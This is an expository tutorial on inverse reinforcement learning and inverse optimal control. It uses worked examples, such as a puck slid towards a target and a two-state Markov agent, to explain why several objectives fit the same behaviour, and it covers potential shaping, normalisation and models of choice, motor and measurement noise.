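# Identifying and plotting an objective inferred from noisy behaviour

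## What is observed, what is inferred, and why several objectives can fit

Inferring an objective from behaviour means watching a person, an animal or a machine act and working out what it is trying to achieve. The observer sees the actions and their circumstances but not the objective. The observer therefore assumes a rule that links objectives to actions, usually that the agent does roughly what is best by its own standard, with some noise, and looks for an objective under which the actions would make sense. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and control engineers call it inverse optimal control. Economists do much the same thing when they estimate preferences from choices over time, which they call structural estimation. In all these fields, several objectives can usually account for the same actions. A woman who walks to work every day may enjoy the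 exercise or may hate the bus, and watching her make the same walk on more days will not show which.

### Objectives, policies and decisions over time

To calculate with an objective, we can write it as a function that assigns a number to each outcome. An agent tries to minimise a cost function, such as a traveller's fare plus a price for each minute lost. It tries to maximise a reward function. Negating one gives the other, and the choice of term mostly depends on the field. Movement researchers speak of costs or losses, machine-learning researchers of rewards, and economists of utility.

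A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, a driver's policy might include stopping at an amber light four times out of five, whether the driver cares about safety or about fines.

The standard way to describe choices that affect later choices is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor. For a taxi driver, the state might be the place and the hour, the action a turn or a stop, and the reward the fare less the fuel, while traffic makes the next state uncertain. The discount factor γ, a number between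 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, times as much as the same reward now. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy, or from a sample of the actions it produces.

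### A puck and a target

The simplest case has a single step, so that no discounting enters. A person slides a puck towards a target at distance s, and the puck stops at distance r. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, fitted models to an experiment of this kind. Participants held down a button, and the length of the press set how far a simulated puck travelled across a screen towards targets between 1 and 5 virtual metres away. One of the cost functions they consider is

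β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r²

The term (s − r)² penalizes missing, and r² penalizes longer slides, which take a harder push or a longer press. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. When β is near 1, accuracy matters most; at lower values, effort also matters.

What should a person with this cost do? Multiplying out gives r² − 2βsr + βs², and completing the square gives

(r − βs)² + β(1 − β)s²

Only the squared bracket contains r, and it is smallest, at zero, when r = βs. The best response is therefore to stop the puck at a fraction β of the target's distance. This leaves only β(1 − β)s², which no choice of r can reduce. With β = 0.9 and a target at 4 metres, the person should slide the puck 3.6 metres, which gives a total of 1.44, compared with 1.6 for a perfect hit. The undershoot is optimal by the person's own standard, although an experimenter who had asked for accuracy would score it as a mistake.

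Pucks do not stop exactly where people aim them. If the scatter is the same size at every distance, it adds a constant to the average cost and the best aim stays at βs. In the model of Straub and colleagues, the scatter grows in proportion to the distance, so longer slides are riskier and the best aim is shorter than βs. Motor noise alone can therefore cause some undershoot. By their formula, a person who knows the distance exactly, cares only about accuracy (β = 1) and has a motor noise of 0.23, one of the values in their simulations, should aim at about 92 per cent of the distance.

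### What a researcher can conclude from pairs of distances

The researcher sees only a list of pairs (s, r), not the reasoning behind them. Suppose three slides gave the pairs (2, 1.8), (3, 2.8) and (4, 3.5), in metres, and the researcher assumes that r scatters around βs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. This assumption is the behaviour model, the rule that turns an objective into noisy observed actions.

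The likelihood of a value of β is the probability that the behaviour model assigns to the observed slides if that value is true. If the noise is bell-shaped and constant in size, the likelihood peaks at the sum of s·r divided by the sum of s², which here is 26/29, or about 0.90. The value β = 1, which represents a person who ignores effort, has about 18 per cent of the peak likelihood. The three slides therefore suggest that the person has some concern for effort, but they could also have come from someone who ignores it.

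The prior is what the researcher assumes about β before seeing the data, for instance that every value from 0.5 to 1, the range Straub and colleagues use for this weight, is equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the probability distribution over β after seeing the data. In the example, the posterior has a single peak near 0.90 and is zero above 1 because the prior excludes those values. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied the same reasoning to whole reward functions in a Markov decision process, which gives a distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

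The person sliding the puck also has a prior, which is separate from the researcher's. In the account of Straub and colleagues, the person receives a noisy sensory measurement of the distance, combines it with a belief about where targets tend to lie, and acts on the result. That belief is the agent's prior, and the researcher has to infer it along with the cost and the noise.

The figure of 0.90 measures how far short the slides fall. Reading it as a weight on effort assumes that effort is the reason. A person who expected near targets would also fall short, because the expectation would shrink the perceived distance. So would a person who disliked overshooting. Straub and colleagues write that dislike as a squared error with a different weight on each side of the target, and in one of their simulations an overshoot is penalized about two and a half times as heavily as an undershoot of the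 same size. Such a person would aim short to leave a margin for scatter. If the puck always stopped where they aimed it, they would aim straight at the target.

The possibility of a hidden second cost also arises in real experiments. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* describes a task whose stated goal was to end a movement as close as possible to the target. The participants seemed to be weighing something else too, which the researchers modelled as a cost of departing from the endpoint already planned, possibly due to the effort of replanning. The researchers assumed this cost to account for the behaviour, so it is open to the same doubt as reading β as effort.

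### Two ways in which data can fall short

A parameter is identifiable when the data can determine its value, which requires that different values give different distributions of behaviour. The data can fail to determine it for two different reasons.

Structural non-identifiability means that different parameter values predict exactly the same behaviour, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If accuracy and effort have separate weights A and B in place of β and 1 − β, the best response becomes r = As/(A + B). A person with weights 9 and 1 then slides the puck exactly as a person with weights 18 and 2 does. Making the weights add up to 1 removes the problem, which is one reason to write the cost with a single β.

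That example is harmless, since doubling every cost only changes the units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare such changes to counting in cents instead of dollars and call the resulting ambiguity representational. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, where the rival objectives differ in substance but fit the behaviour equally well in the observed situation. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, lies on the way and carries a smaller reward. Both explanations fit the same path. When the maze is rebuilt so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which rules out the explanation that only x is rewarding.

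The puck example has the same sort of ambiguity. A person whose cost is (r − 0.9s)² prefers to stop at nine tenths of the distance and does not care about effort. This cost is the original cost for β = 0.9 minus the term 0.09s². Since that term does not depend on r, this person and someone with the original cost behave identically at every distance, however large the noise.

Practical non-identifiability is a milder problem in which the values predict slightly different behaviour, but the data are too few or too noisy to show it. For a target at 4 metres, the best stopping points for β = 0.90 and β = 0.92 are 8 centimetres apart. If single slides scatter by 30 centimetres, the average of ten slides is uncertain by about 9.5 centimetres, which is too much to show the difference clearly. Averaging 400 slides reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 centimetres, so the difference becomes clear.

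In the puck experiment, Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to the slides of one participant who tended to undershoot slightly. These included plain squared error, two with an effort term and two that treat overshoots and undershoots differently. The comparison was inconclusive, and the estimate of the participant's own prior was very uncertain. The same procedure did favour one candidate, absolute error plus squared effort, for another participant in a task that required pressing with a set force. The puck comparison was therefore inconclusive at least partly because of the limits of that participant's data.

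### Where the problem came from

Economists were the first to infer objectives from behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what consumers prefer from what they buy, an approach called revealed preference. Rawat and Rust trace later work through Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of choices that look random to an outsider who does not see everything that influences the chooser, and through Rust's 1987 extension of that model to decisions that unfold over time. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal, meaning that it minimises some cost.

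In machine learning, the standard starting point is *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and found it very large, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this does not show that the chosen reward is the true one. Russell had already noticed the problem in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with observing that it would remain even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

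Research on movement joined the two traditions. *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control* (2004) used economists' methods to recover curves of equal loss from people's choices in a task involving forces. The curves were similar across people, but no simple function of the experimental variables described them well. The researchers concluded that starting from an assumed loss function is likely to miss interesting parts of the behaviour. The same objection applies to the puck's formula, which uses squares largely because they make the algebra easy.

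### When the wrong objective is good enough, and when it is not

If the only aim is to predict the next slide in the same experiment, an odd taste for nine tenths explains the behaviour as well as a dislike of effort does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that whether this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a machine to copy a skill can use any inferred reward that helps with the copying, but someone who wants to know what the demonstrator is after needs the demonstrator's own reward. They also prove that, for the three most common behaviour models, the remaining ambiguity does no harm when the reward is used in the environment where it was learned, provided that the behaviour model is correct. This guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes.

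Two objectives that agree on every recorded slide of the puck can disagree once the player also chooses the target. Suppose the targets are at 1 metre and 5 metres. Under the original cost with β = 0.9, the lowest possible cost is 0.09 at the near target and 2.25 at the far one, so the player chooses the near one. Under (r − 0.9s)², the lowest cost is zero at both, so the player has no reason to prefer either. The objectives differ by a term that depends only on the target distance s. This term doesn't affect the best r for a given target, but it does affect which target is best.

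The rival explanations of the undershoot can be distinguished in the same way. A lighter puck would correct the undershoot if the player dislikes effort, but it would do little if the player expects targets to be near. In that case, giving the player a tape measure would help.

Rawat and Rust give a general method for constructing a wrong reward that, under the usual model of noisy choice, reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. The method sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, in effect rewarding the agent for doing what it usually does. This reward differs from the true one by a potential-shaping term, which is built from the values of the present and next states. The term leaves choices unchanged only while the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. Their example is a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city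 traffic. If the inference has confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

Economists face the same risk when they predict behaviour under conditions nobody has yet seen. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little to show how buyers would respond to a lower one. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and, as Rawat and Rust report, calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A model with the wrong preferences could have matched the existing car market just as well and still misjudged the reform. Some predictions avoid this risk because they are the same under all the preferences that fit.

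The survey describes an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) in which a simulated four-legged robot trained by imitation failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. A second method, which learned a reward separately from the effects of the original environment, let the robot develop a new crawling gait. The proof behind that method covers only environments without randomness where the reward depends on the state and not on the action, so it does not cover a penalty for effort like the puck player's.

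## Find the changes to an objective that leave behaviour the same

Some changes to an objective do not affect the agent's behaviour, and a researcher can work out which ones on paper before collecting any data. Two objectives that differ only by such a change are equivalent, so a fitting program could equally well return either. Which changes leave behaviour the same depends on the behaviour model and on whether the agent's actions affect what happens next.

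### One slide at a time

The puck player's cost is C(r, s), where r is the stopping distance and s is the target distance. Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number doesn't change the best slide. Neither does adding any function g(s), because it changes the cost of every slide towards a given target by the same amount. The odd preference for nine tenths of the distance came from adding g(s) = −0.09s² to the original cost.

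If the player always aims for the lowest average cost, the multiplier can even change from one target to the next. Dividing the original cost by s² gives

β(1 − r/s)² + (1 − β)(r/s)²

Someone with this cost function judges misses in proportion to the distance, so a 10-centimetre miss at 1 metre matters as much as a 50-centimetre miss at 5 metres. If the puck stops where they aim it, their best slide is still βs, so the best slides cannot show whether a player judges misses in metres or in proportion to the distance.

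The scatter of the slides might distinguish the two costs. A softmax agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(−cost/λ), where λ is the temperature, so higher-cost slides are rarer but still occur. Under the original cost, a softmax player's slides scatter equally widely around βs at every distance. Under the proportional cost, the scatter grows with distance. But in the model of Straub and colleagues, clumsiness also makes the scatter grow with distance, so the researcher would need to know how much of it comes from the player's choices. The scatter doesn't reveal g(s), because adding that term multiplies the weight of every slide towards a given target by the same factor. Multiplying the whole cost by a constant greater than 1 makes choices more consistent, unless the temperature rises by the same factor.

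Replacing the objective with an increasing function of itself, such as its square root, is sure to leave behaviour the same only if the player controls the outcome exactly. Suppose one slide is certain to miss by 3 centimetres and another misses by 0 or 5 centimetres with equal chances. A player who minimises the average miss prefers the second slide (2.5 against 3), but a player who minimises the average squared miss prefers the first (9 against 12.5).

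### When actions change the next situation

Over a sequence of decisions, adding g(s) can change behaviour, because the agent's actions affect which situations come next. A taxi driver who received an extra 5 euros for every step spent at the airport would spend more time there.

We can neutralise such a bonus by charging for it at the right moments. Give the airport a potential Φ of 5 and every other place a potential of 0, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, driving to the airport then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving costs 5, and if the driver leaves one step after setting out for the airport, that loss is worth 4.5 at the time of setting out. Each step of waiting costs 0.5, which exactly offsets the benefit of putting off the exit charge. This is potential shaping, and it works for any potentials because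 the additions cancel along every route:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, so the two cancel. The only exception is the potential of the starting place, which the driver can no longer change. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

Someone inferring an objective has a different problem. They know one environment and one policy, and they need every reward that fits.

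### Every reward that fits a softmax agent

For softmax agents, Cao and colleagues solved this problem completely. Their agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus, at each step, λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Economists usually assume instead that a shock that only the agent sees is added to each option's reward at each step, and that the agent always takes the best option. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks follow a standard, lopsided bell-shaped distribution, the two accounts give the same policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

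Let V(s) be the total that the agent expects from state s onwards, entropy included, and Q(s,a) the total it expects if it takes action a first. Then, with natural logarithms throughout,

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over the actions

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

where f is the reward and π(a|s) the probability of action a in state s. Taking the logarithm of the last line, multiplying by λ and putting in the first line for Q gives λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Rearranged, this is

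f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Any reward that produces the policy must have this form, where V is that reward's value function. Conversely, replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that explains the policy exactly.

Adding γE[v(s′)] to the reward built with v gives λ log π(a|s) + v(s), which plays the role of Q. Dividing this by λ, exponentiating and summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the second equation above, which V must satisfy, and it is the only function that does. If the largest difference between two solutions were D, their Q-values would differ by at most γD. Changing the Q-values by at most γD changes λ times the logarithm of the sum by at most γD, so the solutions would also differ by at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero. Therefore v is the agent's value function, and the third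 equation returns the policy we started with.

An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards. The policy gives 3 independent probabilities in each state, or 300 numbers, so 100 remain undetermined, one value of v for each state. One of these 100 is trivial, since adding a constant to v only adds a constant to every reward. The other 99 are potentials in the sense of the taxi example, with the sign reversed. Two rewards give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by shaping, and Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with the equivalent result for their models in 2002.

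More demonstrations would not help, because the derivation already assumes that the researcher knows the policy perfectly. Algorithms that return a single reward fix some v, sometimes implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, which treats a path's probability as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, in effect assumes v is constant. They interpret this as assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

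### Two states and a fair coin

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, stay and switch. Stay keeps the agent in its current state, and switch moves it to the other. In both states, the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. This example uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

A reward of zero everywhere explains this behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. In the formula, this reward corresponds to v = 6.93 in both states, which is the discounted sum of an entropy bonus of log 2 = 0.69 at every step.

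If v = 0 in state 1 and v = 10 in state 2, the formula gives the rewards in the second column of the table.

| Action | Reward | 0.9 × value of next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Switch from 1 to 2 | −9.69 | 9 | −0.69 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0.31 | 9 | 9.31 |
| Switch from 2 to 1 | 9.31 | 0 | 9.31 |

The two Q-values within each state are equal, so the agent still chooses each action with probability one half. The state values are also correct, since log(2 × exp(−0.69)) is 0 in state 1 and log(2 × exp(9.31)) is 9.31 + 0.69 = 10 in state 2.

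Apart from the 0.69 that every action loses, the agent loses 9 on entering state 2, gains 1 for each step it stays there and gains 10 on leaving. At this discount factor, these rewards sum to exactly zero after discounting, however long the agent stays. Someone who saw only the rewards might well conclude that the agent wants to avoid state 2 and to leave it once there. Swapping the two values of v fits the behaviour equally well but suggests the opposite preference. The rewards would no longer cancel if the discount factor or the effects of the actions changed, so a researcher who can arrange such a change can use it to tell the rewards apart.

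### What three kinds of agent give away

Skalse and Abate call the softmax agent above a maximum-causal-entropy agent. They compare it with an optimal agent, which always takes a best action, and with a Boltzmann-rational agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent also picks actions by a softmax rule, but it computes Q as if it would act optimally from the next step on, and it gets no entropy bonus.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, V(s) is the largest Q in the state. The policy therefore fixes how far each action's Q falls below the best action's, which is λ times the log of the best action's probability divided by that action's. v is again free, so the ambiguity is still shaping. In the coin example, v = (0, 10) gives rewards of 0, −9, 1 and 10. This is the deposit scheme without the 0.69, which only offset the entropy bonus.

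The two models have the same ambiguity but are not interchangeable. Suppose the agent still tosses a coin in state 1 but stays in state 2 four times out of five. With the same v, the rewards inferred under the two models differ by 0.69 in state 1 and by 0.22 in state 2. Shaping cannot produce that difference, so choosing the wrong model gives a reward outside the correct set.

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals much less about its objective. If it always moves to state 2 and stays there, we learn that these actions are at least as good as the alternatives, but not by how much. Staying in state 1 might be worse by a cent or by a million euros. The agent would behave the same way after shaping, any positive rescaling of the objective, or the addition of penalties of any size on actions it never takes. Similarly, an optimal puck player who could place the puck exactly would show only where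 the cost is lowest. The scatter of a softmax player's shots would show the whole curve, as C(r, s) = −λ log p(r|s) + g(s), where p(r|s) is the probability density of stopping at r. This is the general formula for the case with no future steps.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which adds another ambiguity for all three agents. Suppose an action leads to rain or sunshine with equal probability. A reward of 10 for sunshine and −10 for rain has the same average as a reward of zero for both, and these agents respond only to the average. Cao and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the next state, arguing that they add nothing in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate reply that this simplification hides structure. The disagreement matters once the probabilities of rain and sunshine change, because the two rewards then have different averages.

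### Large spaces and places the agent never goes

Real problems rarely have a short list of states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for states that vary continuously, such as a position on a road, with a finite set of actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows the actions to vary continuously too, such as how hard a player pushes, in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

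They also show that behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on sets of states and actions that the agent has no chance of visiting. If the two-state world had a third state behind a locked door, that state's reward could be zero or a million without affecting behaviour. In a continuous space, the reward can also change at single points. For example, the cost of slides to a target at exactly 3 metres could be anything, since a target drawn at random from a range has no chance of lying at exactly that distance.

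The places a softmax agent never visits depend on the environment and the starting point, not on the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this from the fact that such an agent has a nonzero probability of taking every action. If a softmax agent never enters a room, it therefore could not get in, whereas an optimal agent might stay out because it dislikes the room. A finite record can also miss a room that a softmax agent enters once in a thousand days, but longer observation would fix that.

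An agent's behaviour may not reveal the reward in a state even if the agent visits it. Cao and colleagues describe a starting state to which the agent never returns. Adding the same constant to the reward of every action there doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent always starts in that state and leaves after its first action, whichever action it takes.

### Assumptions that shrink the set

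Researchers often narrow the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward, commonly by making it depend on the state and not on the action. This works well in the coin example. If staying and switching earn the same in state 1, a 50/50 choice means that the two states are worth the same, and only constant rewards fit the behaviour. The restriction fails in a world where every action moves the agent to the other state, because we can't tell from the agent's choices which state it prefers.

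Kang uses the same restriction to assess adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that produced the crawling robot. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's and is meant to split the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Even when training succeeds perfectly in an environment without randomness, the score is the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which a researcher could get by counting choices. Turning the score into a reward requires a state-only reward, an environment without randomness, states that are well enough connected, and training that has fully converged. Kang argues that if any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity comes back.

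A deadline helps identify the reward if the reward stays the same over time. On the last step there is no future reward to weigh, so choices directly reflect differences in immediate reward. Just before the end, the agent with the deposit scheme would almost never give up 9 in reward to enter state 2, while the agent with zero rewards would still choose by coin toss. Cao and colleagues prove that a task with a deadline can fix the reward up to a constant if the value of the final state is known and the actions vary the agent's path enough. In the two-state world, two steps are enough. If the reward may change from step to step, every v is possible again, with a separate v for each time.

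A third restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. Suppose the two-state agent gets a reward of a for being in state 2 and b for switching. These two weights are identifiable because no choice of them reproduces the deposit scheme. For example, a = 1 and b = −9 would give a reward of −8 for leaving state 2, but the scheme gives 10. If a third weight c rewards leaving state 2, then raising a by 1, lowering b by 9 and raising c by 18 adds exactly the deposit scheme. The behaviour does not change, so no data from this world can determine the three weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the undetectable directions are the same for all values of the weights. A researcher can therefore look for them before fitting, without knowing the true values.

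### Sharing a load among fingers

Movement scientists face the same question when they study how the body divides a task among fingers or muscles. They often assume that the objective is a sum of one-variable functions, such as one for each finger's force. In *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011) study when behaviour determines such a sum, using a uniqueness theorem they published with colleagues the year before.

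Three fingers press on a bar, one in the middle and one a centimetre to each side, and must produce a total force of 12 newtons. Whether the cost is the sum of the squared forces or the sum of their fourth powers, each finger should press with 4 newtons, and the two costs also predict equal forces for any other total. If the task also requires a turning effect, with the right finger pressing 6 newtons harder than the left, the squared cost predicts forces of 1, 4 and 7 newtons from left to right, while the fourth-power cost predicts about 0.4, 5.1 and 6.4.

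This is why the theorem needs at least two linear requirements, and observations in which all of them vary. The one-variable costs must also be smooth, and the task must not split into independent parts. If each hand had its own target, doubling the cost for the left hand would not change the person's behaviour, just as using a different multiplier for the puck player's cost at each target would not change the player's.

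When the conditions hold, we can still multiply the whole objective by a positive number, add constants and add certain linear terms without changing behaviour. In the finger example, we could add 3 times the left force, 5 times the middle force and 7 times the right force. That sum equals 5 times the total force plus 2 times the turning effect. The experimenter sets both, so the linear terms depend only on the situation, like g(s) for the puck.

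Terekhov and Zatsiorsky tested two methods of recovering the costs on simulated data, and both succeeded. They also showed that violating the theorem's conditions can lead to incorrect solutions. The simulated data were generated from a sum of one-variable costs, so these tests do not show that people's costs have this form.

### Fixing a scale or a reference action

After listing the equivalent objectives, a researcher usually picks one from each set so that the program has a single answer to report, which is called normalisation. The simplest kind fixes the scale, for instance by making the puck's two weights add up to 1.

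The value of β depends on the units. If we measure the effort term in square centimetres instead of square metres, it becomes 10,000 times as large, and its weight must shrink to match. A player with β = 0.9 then has a β of about 0.99999 but slides the puck exactly as before. The problem also arises with real data. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* fitted a mixture of costs to people's reaching movements. Energy contributed 58 per cent of the total cost on average. For the most typical participant, the geodesic cost, which favours short paths, received a non-negligible weight but contributed less than 1 per cent of the total, so it would have been a mistake to read the weights as the participant's priorities.

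In sequential problems, economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state, usually at zero. Kang gives the proof that this determines every other reward. With λ = 1, the formula for the reference action becomes V(s) = −log π(reference|s) + γE[V(s′)], where the expectation is over the next state after the reference action. This equation has one solution for V, which can then be used to calculate the other rewards.

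The earlier agent, which tosses a coin in state 1 and stays in state 2 four times out of five, shows how much depends on the choice. If we model it as a maximum-causal-entropy agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all three rewards in the table below explain its policy exactly.

| Normalisation | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 4.23 | 0 | −5.62 |
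| Switching earns 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Smallest reward | −0.17 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.65 |

With staying as the reference, the agent seems to receive a large positive reward for entering state 2 and a large negative one for leaving it. With switching as the reference, it seems to mildly prefer staying. The two rewards even differ in which action earns more immediately in state 1. The last row follows Belomestny and colleagues, who propose choosing the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They describe this reward as one representative of the set and do not claim that it removes the ambiguity. It avoids large values that cancel each other, which also makes it easier to plot.

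Kang calls the reference action a normalisation, not a restriction, meaning that it rules out no pattern of behaviour. This is right for predictions in the same environment, but the rows of the table would imply different behaviour if the discount factor changed. Choosing a row is therefore a substantive assumption for anyone who uses the reward in a different environment.

Behaviour can, however, contradict an assumption about the form of the reward. No reward that depends only on the state can explain the agent in the table. Under such a reward, the agent would choose both actions with equal probability in state 1 only if the two states were worth the same, and it would then have to choose with equal probability in state 2 as well. The agent's behaviour in this environment cannot rule out any of the three rows. In all three, and for every other v, staying in state 2 is worth 1.39 more than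 switching once future rewards are included.

A reference value can also come from outside the behaviour. Suppose a researcher studies when a bus company replaces its engines and uses replacement as the reference action. The researcher could set the payoff of replacement from the price of a new engine on the company's invoices. That price is evidence about the objective, so it gives the other rewards a meaningful level. If the researcher instead set the payoff to zero for convenience, the levels of the other rewards would depend on that arbitrary choice.

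## Choose a model of the noise in behaviour

Which objectives are equivalent depends on the behaviour model, and the least certain part of that model is usually the noise. Two researchers who watch the same slides and agree on the form of the cost can still infer different values of β if they model the noise differently.

### Four sources of scatter

Suppose a player slides the puck many times towards a target 4 metres away, and the stopping points have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. This variation could come from the player's choices, vision or movements, or from the researcher's instruments.

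With noise in choice, the player does not always choose the best aim. A softmax player chooses aims with a higher cost less often, so the scatter reflects the shape of the cost. Under the puck's cost, the aims follow a bell curve around βs whose variance is half the temperature λ. If the whole standard deviation of 30 centimetres comes from choice, the temperature is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

Noise in perception means the player misjudges the distance and then aims well for the wrong place. The resulting scatter is not evidence of how much the player minds missing. But players who know they see poorly may behave differently on average. They may rely on a belief about where targets tend to lie, which can shorten slides much as a dislike of effort would, or walk towards the target for a better look.

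Noise in movement means that the hand does not do quite what the player intends. If the noise grows with distance, it shortens the best aim, as we have seen. To find out by how much, suppose that a player who aims at a sees the puck stop at a(1 + σε), where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve and σ sets the clumsiness. Apart from terms without a, the average cost is (a − βs)² + σ²a², which is smallest at

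a = βs/(1 + σ²)

A player with β = 1 and σ = 1/3, who cares only about accuracy, should therefore aim at 0.9s. On average, this player slides the puck as far as an effort-averse player with β = 0.9 whose scatter has a constant size. Only the spread of the slides distinguishes the two. The first player's slides scatter by 30 centimetres around the aim for a 1-metre target and by 1.2 metres for a 4-metre target, while the effort-averse player's scatter is the same for both.

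*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version for movements with linear dynamics and squared costs. With noise of constant size, the average path depends only on the costs. If the noise grows with the motor command or with the quantity the person perceives, the average path also depends on the noise, so a researcher has to estimate both the costs and the noise to explain even the average movement.

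Noise in measurement affects only the researcher's record. Errors in the recorded stopping points widen the scatter, and a researcher who mistakes them for noise in choice will think the player less particular than they are. Errors in the recorded target distances do more harm. Suppose the targets lie anywhere between 1 and 5 metres away, and the researcher paces out the distances with errors of about a metre that are independent of the true distance. For a player with β = 1, the estimate used earlier for the three slides, which takes the target distances as exact, then settles at about 0.91 however many slides the researcher records, so the measurement errors make the player seem to dislike effort.

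Measuring each kind of noise separately helps, where possible. Suppose the player repeats a press of one fixed length and the puck's landing point has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, while the camera's error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Together these account for 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 square metres of the total variance of 0.09. If the player sees the target perfectly, the remaining 0.04 is noise in choice, which gives a temperature of 0.08. Treating all the variance as noise in choice would give 0.18.

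### How much randomness is useful

Noise in choice is useful because a person who never errs shows only which of two options is better, not by how much.

A softmax chooser picks option A over option B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/λ)), where Δ is A's reward minus B's and λ is the temperature. If the chooser picks A 73 per cent of the time, Δ/λ = ln(73/27) ≈ 1, so the difference in reward is about λ. At 88 per cent, it is about 2λ.

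The temperature λ affects how precisely the choices determine the gap. The Fisher information measures this precision. For this model it is p(1 − p)/λ² per choice, where p is the probability of picking A. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI), where I is the information per choice. The table assumes a true gap of 1 and a known temperature.

| Temperature | Share of choices for A | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
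|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 | about 240 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.06 | about 1,700 |

At temperature 0.1, the chooser errs about once in 22,000 choices, so a few hundred choices show only As, which would fit any large gap. The formula is only rough here because the estimate rests on one or two errors. At temperature 2, the chooser errs often, but the gap barely affects how often. Choices are most informative about the gap at a temperature of about 0.42, where the chooser picks the better option 92 per cent of the time. The best temperature scales with the gap, so a person's choices may be informative about one pair of options but almost useless for another.

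If the researcher does not know the temperature, the choices determine only the ratio Δ/λ. A gap of 1 at temperature 1 and a gap of 3 at temperature 3 both give a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better option, so observing more choices cannot distinguish them. Measuring the gap in known units, such as money, can. Suppose a commuter takes the train instead of the bus 73 per cent of the time, and the share drops to half when the train fare rises by 1 euro. If nothing else has changed, the original gap was worth 1 euro. Since a 73 per cent share implies a ratio of 1, the temperature is also 1 euro.

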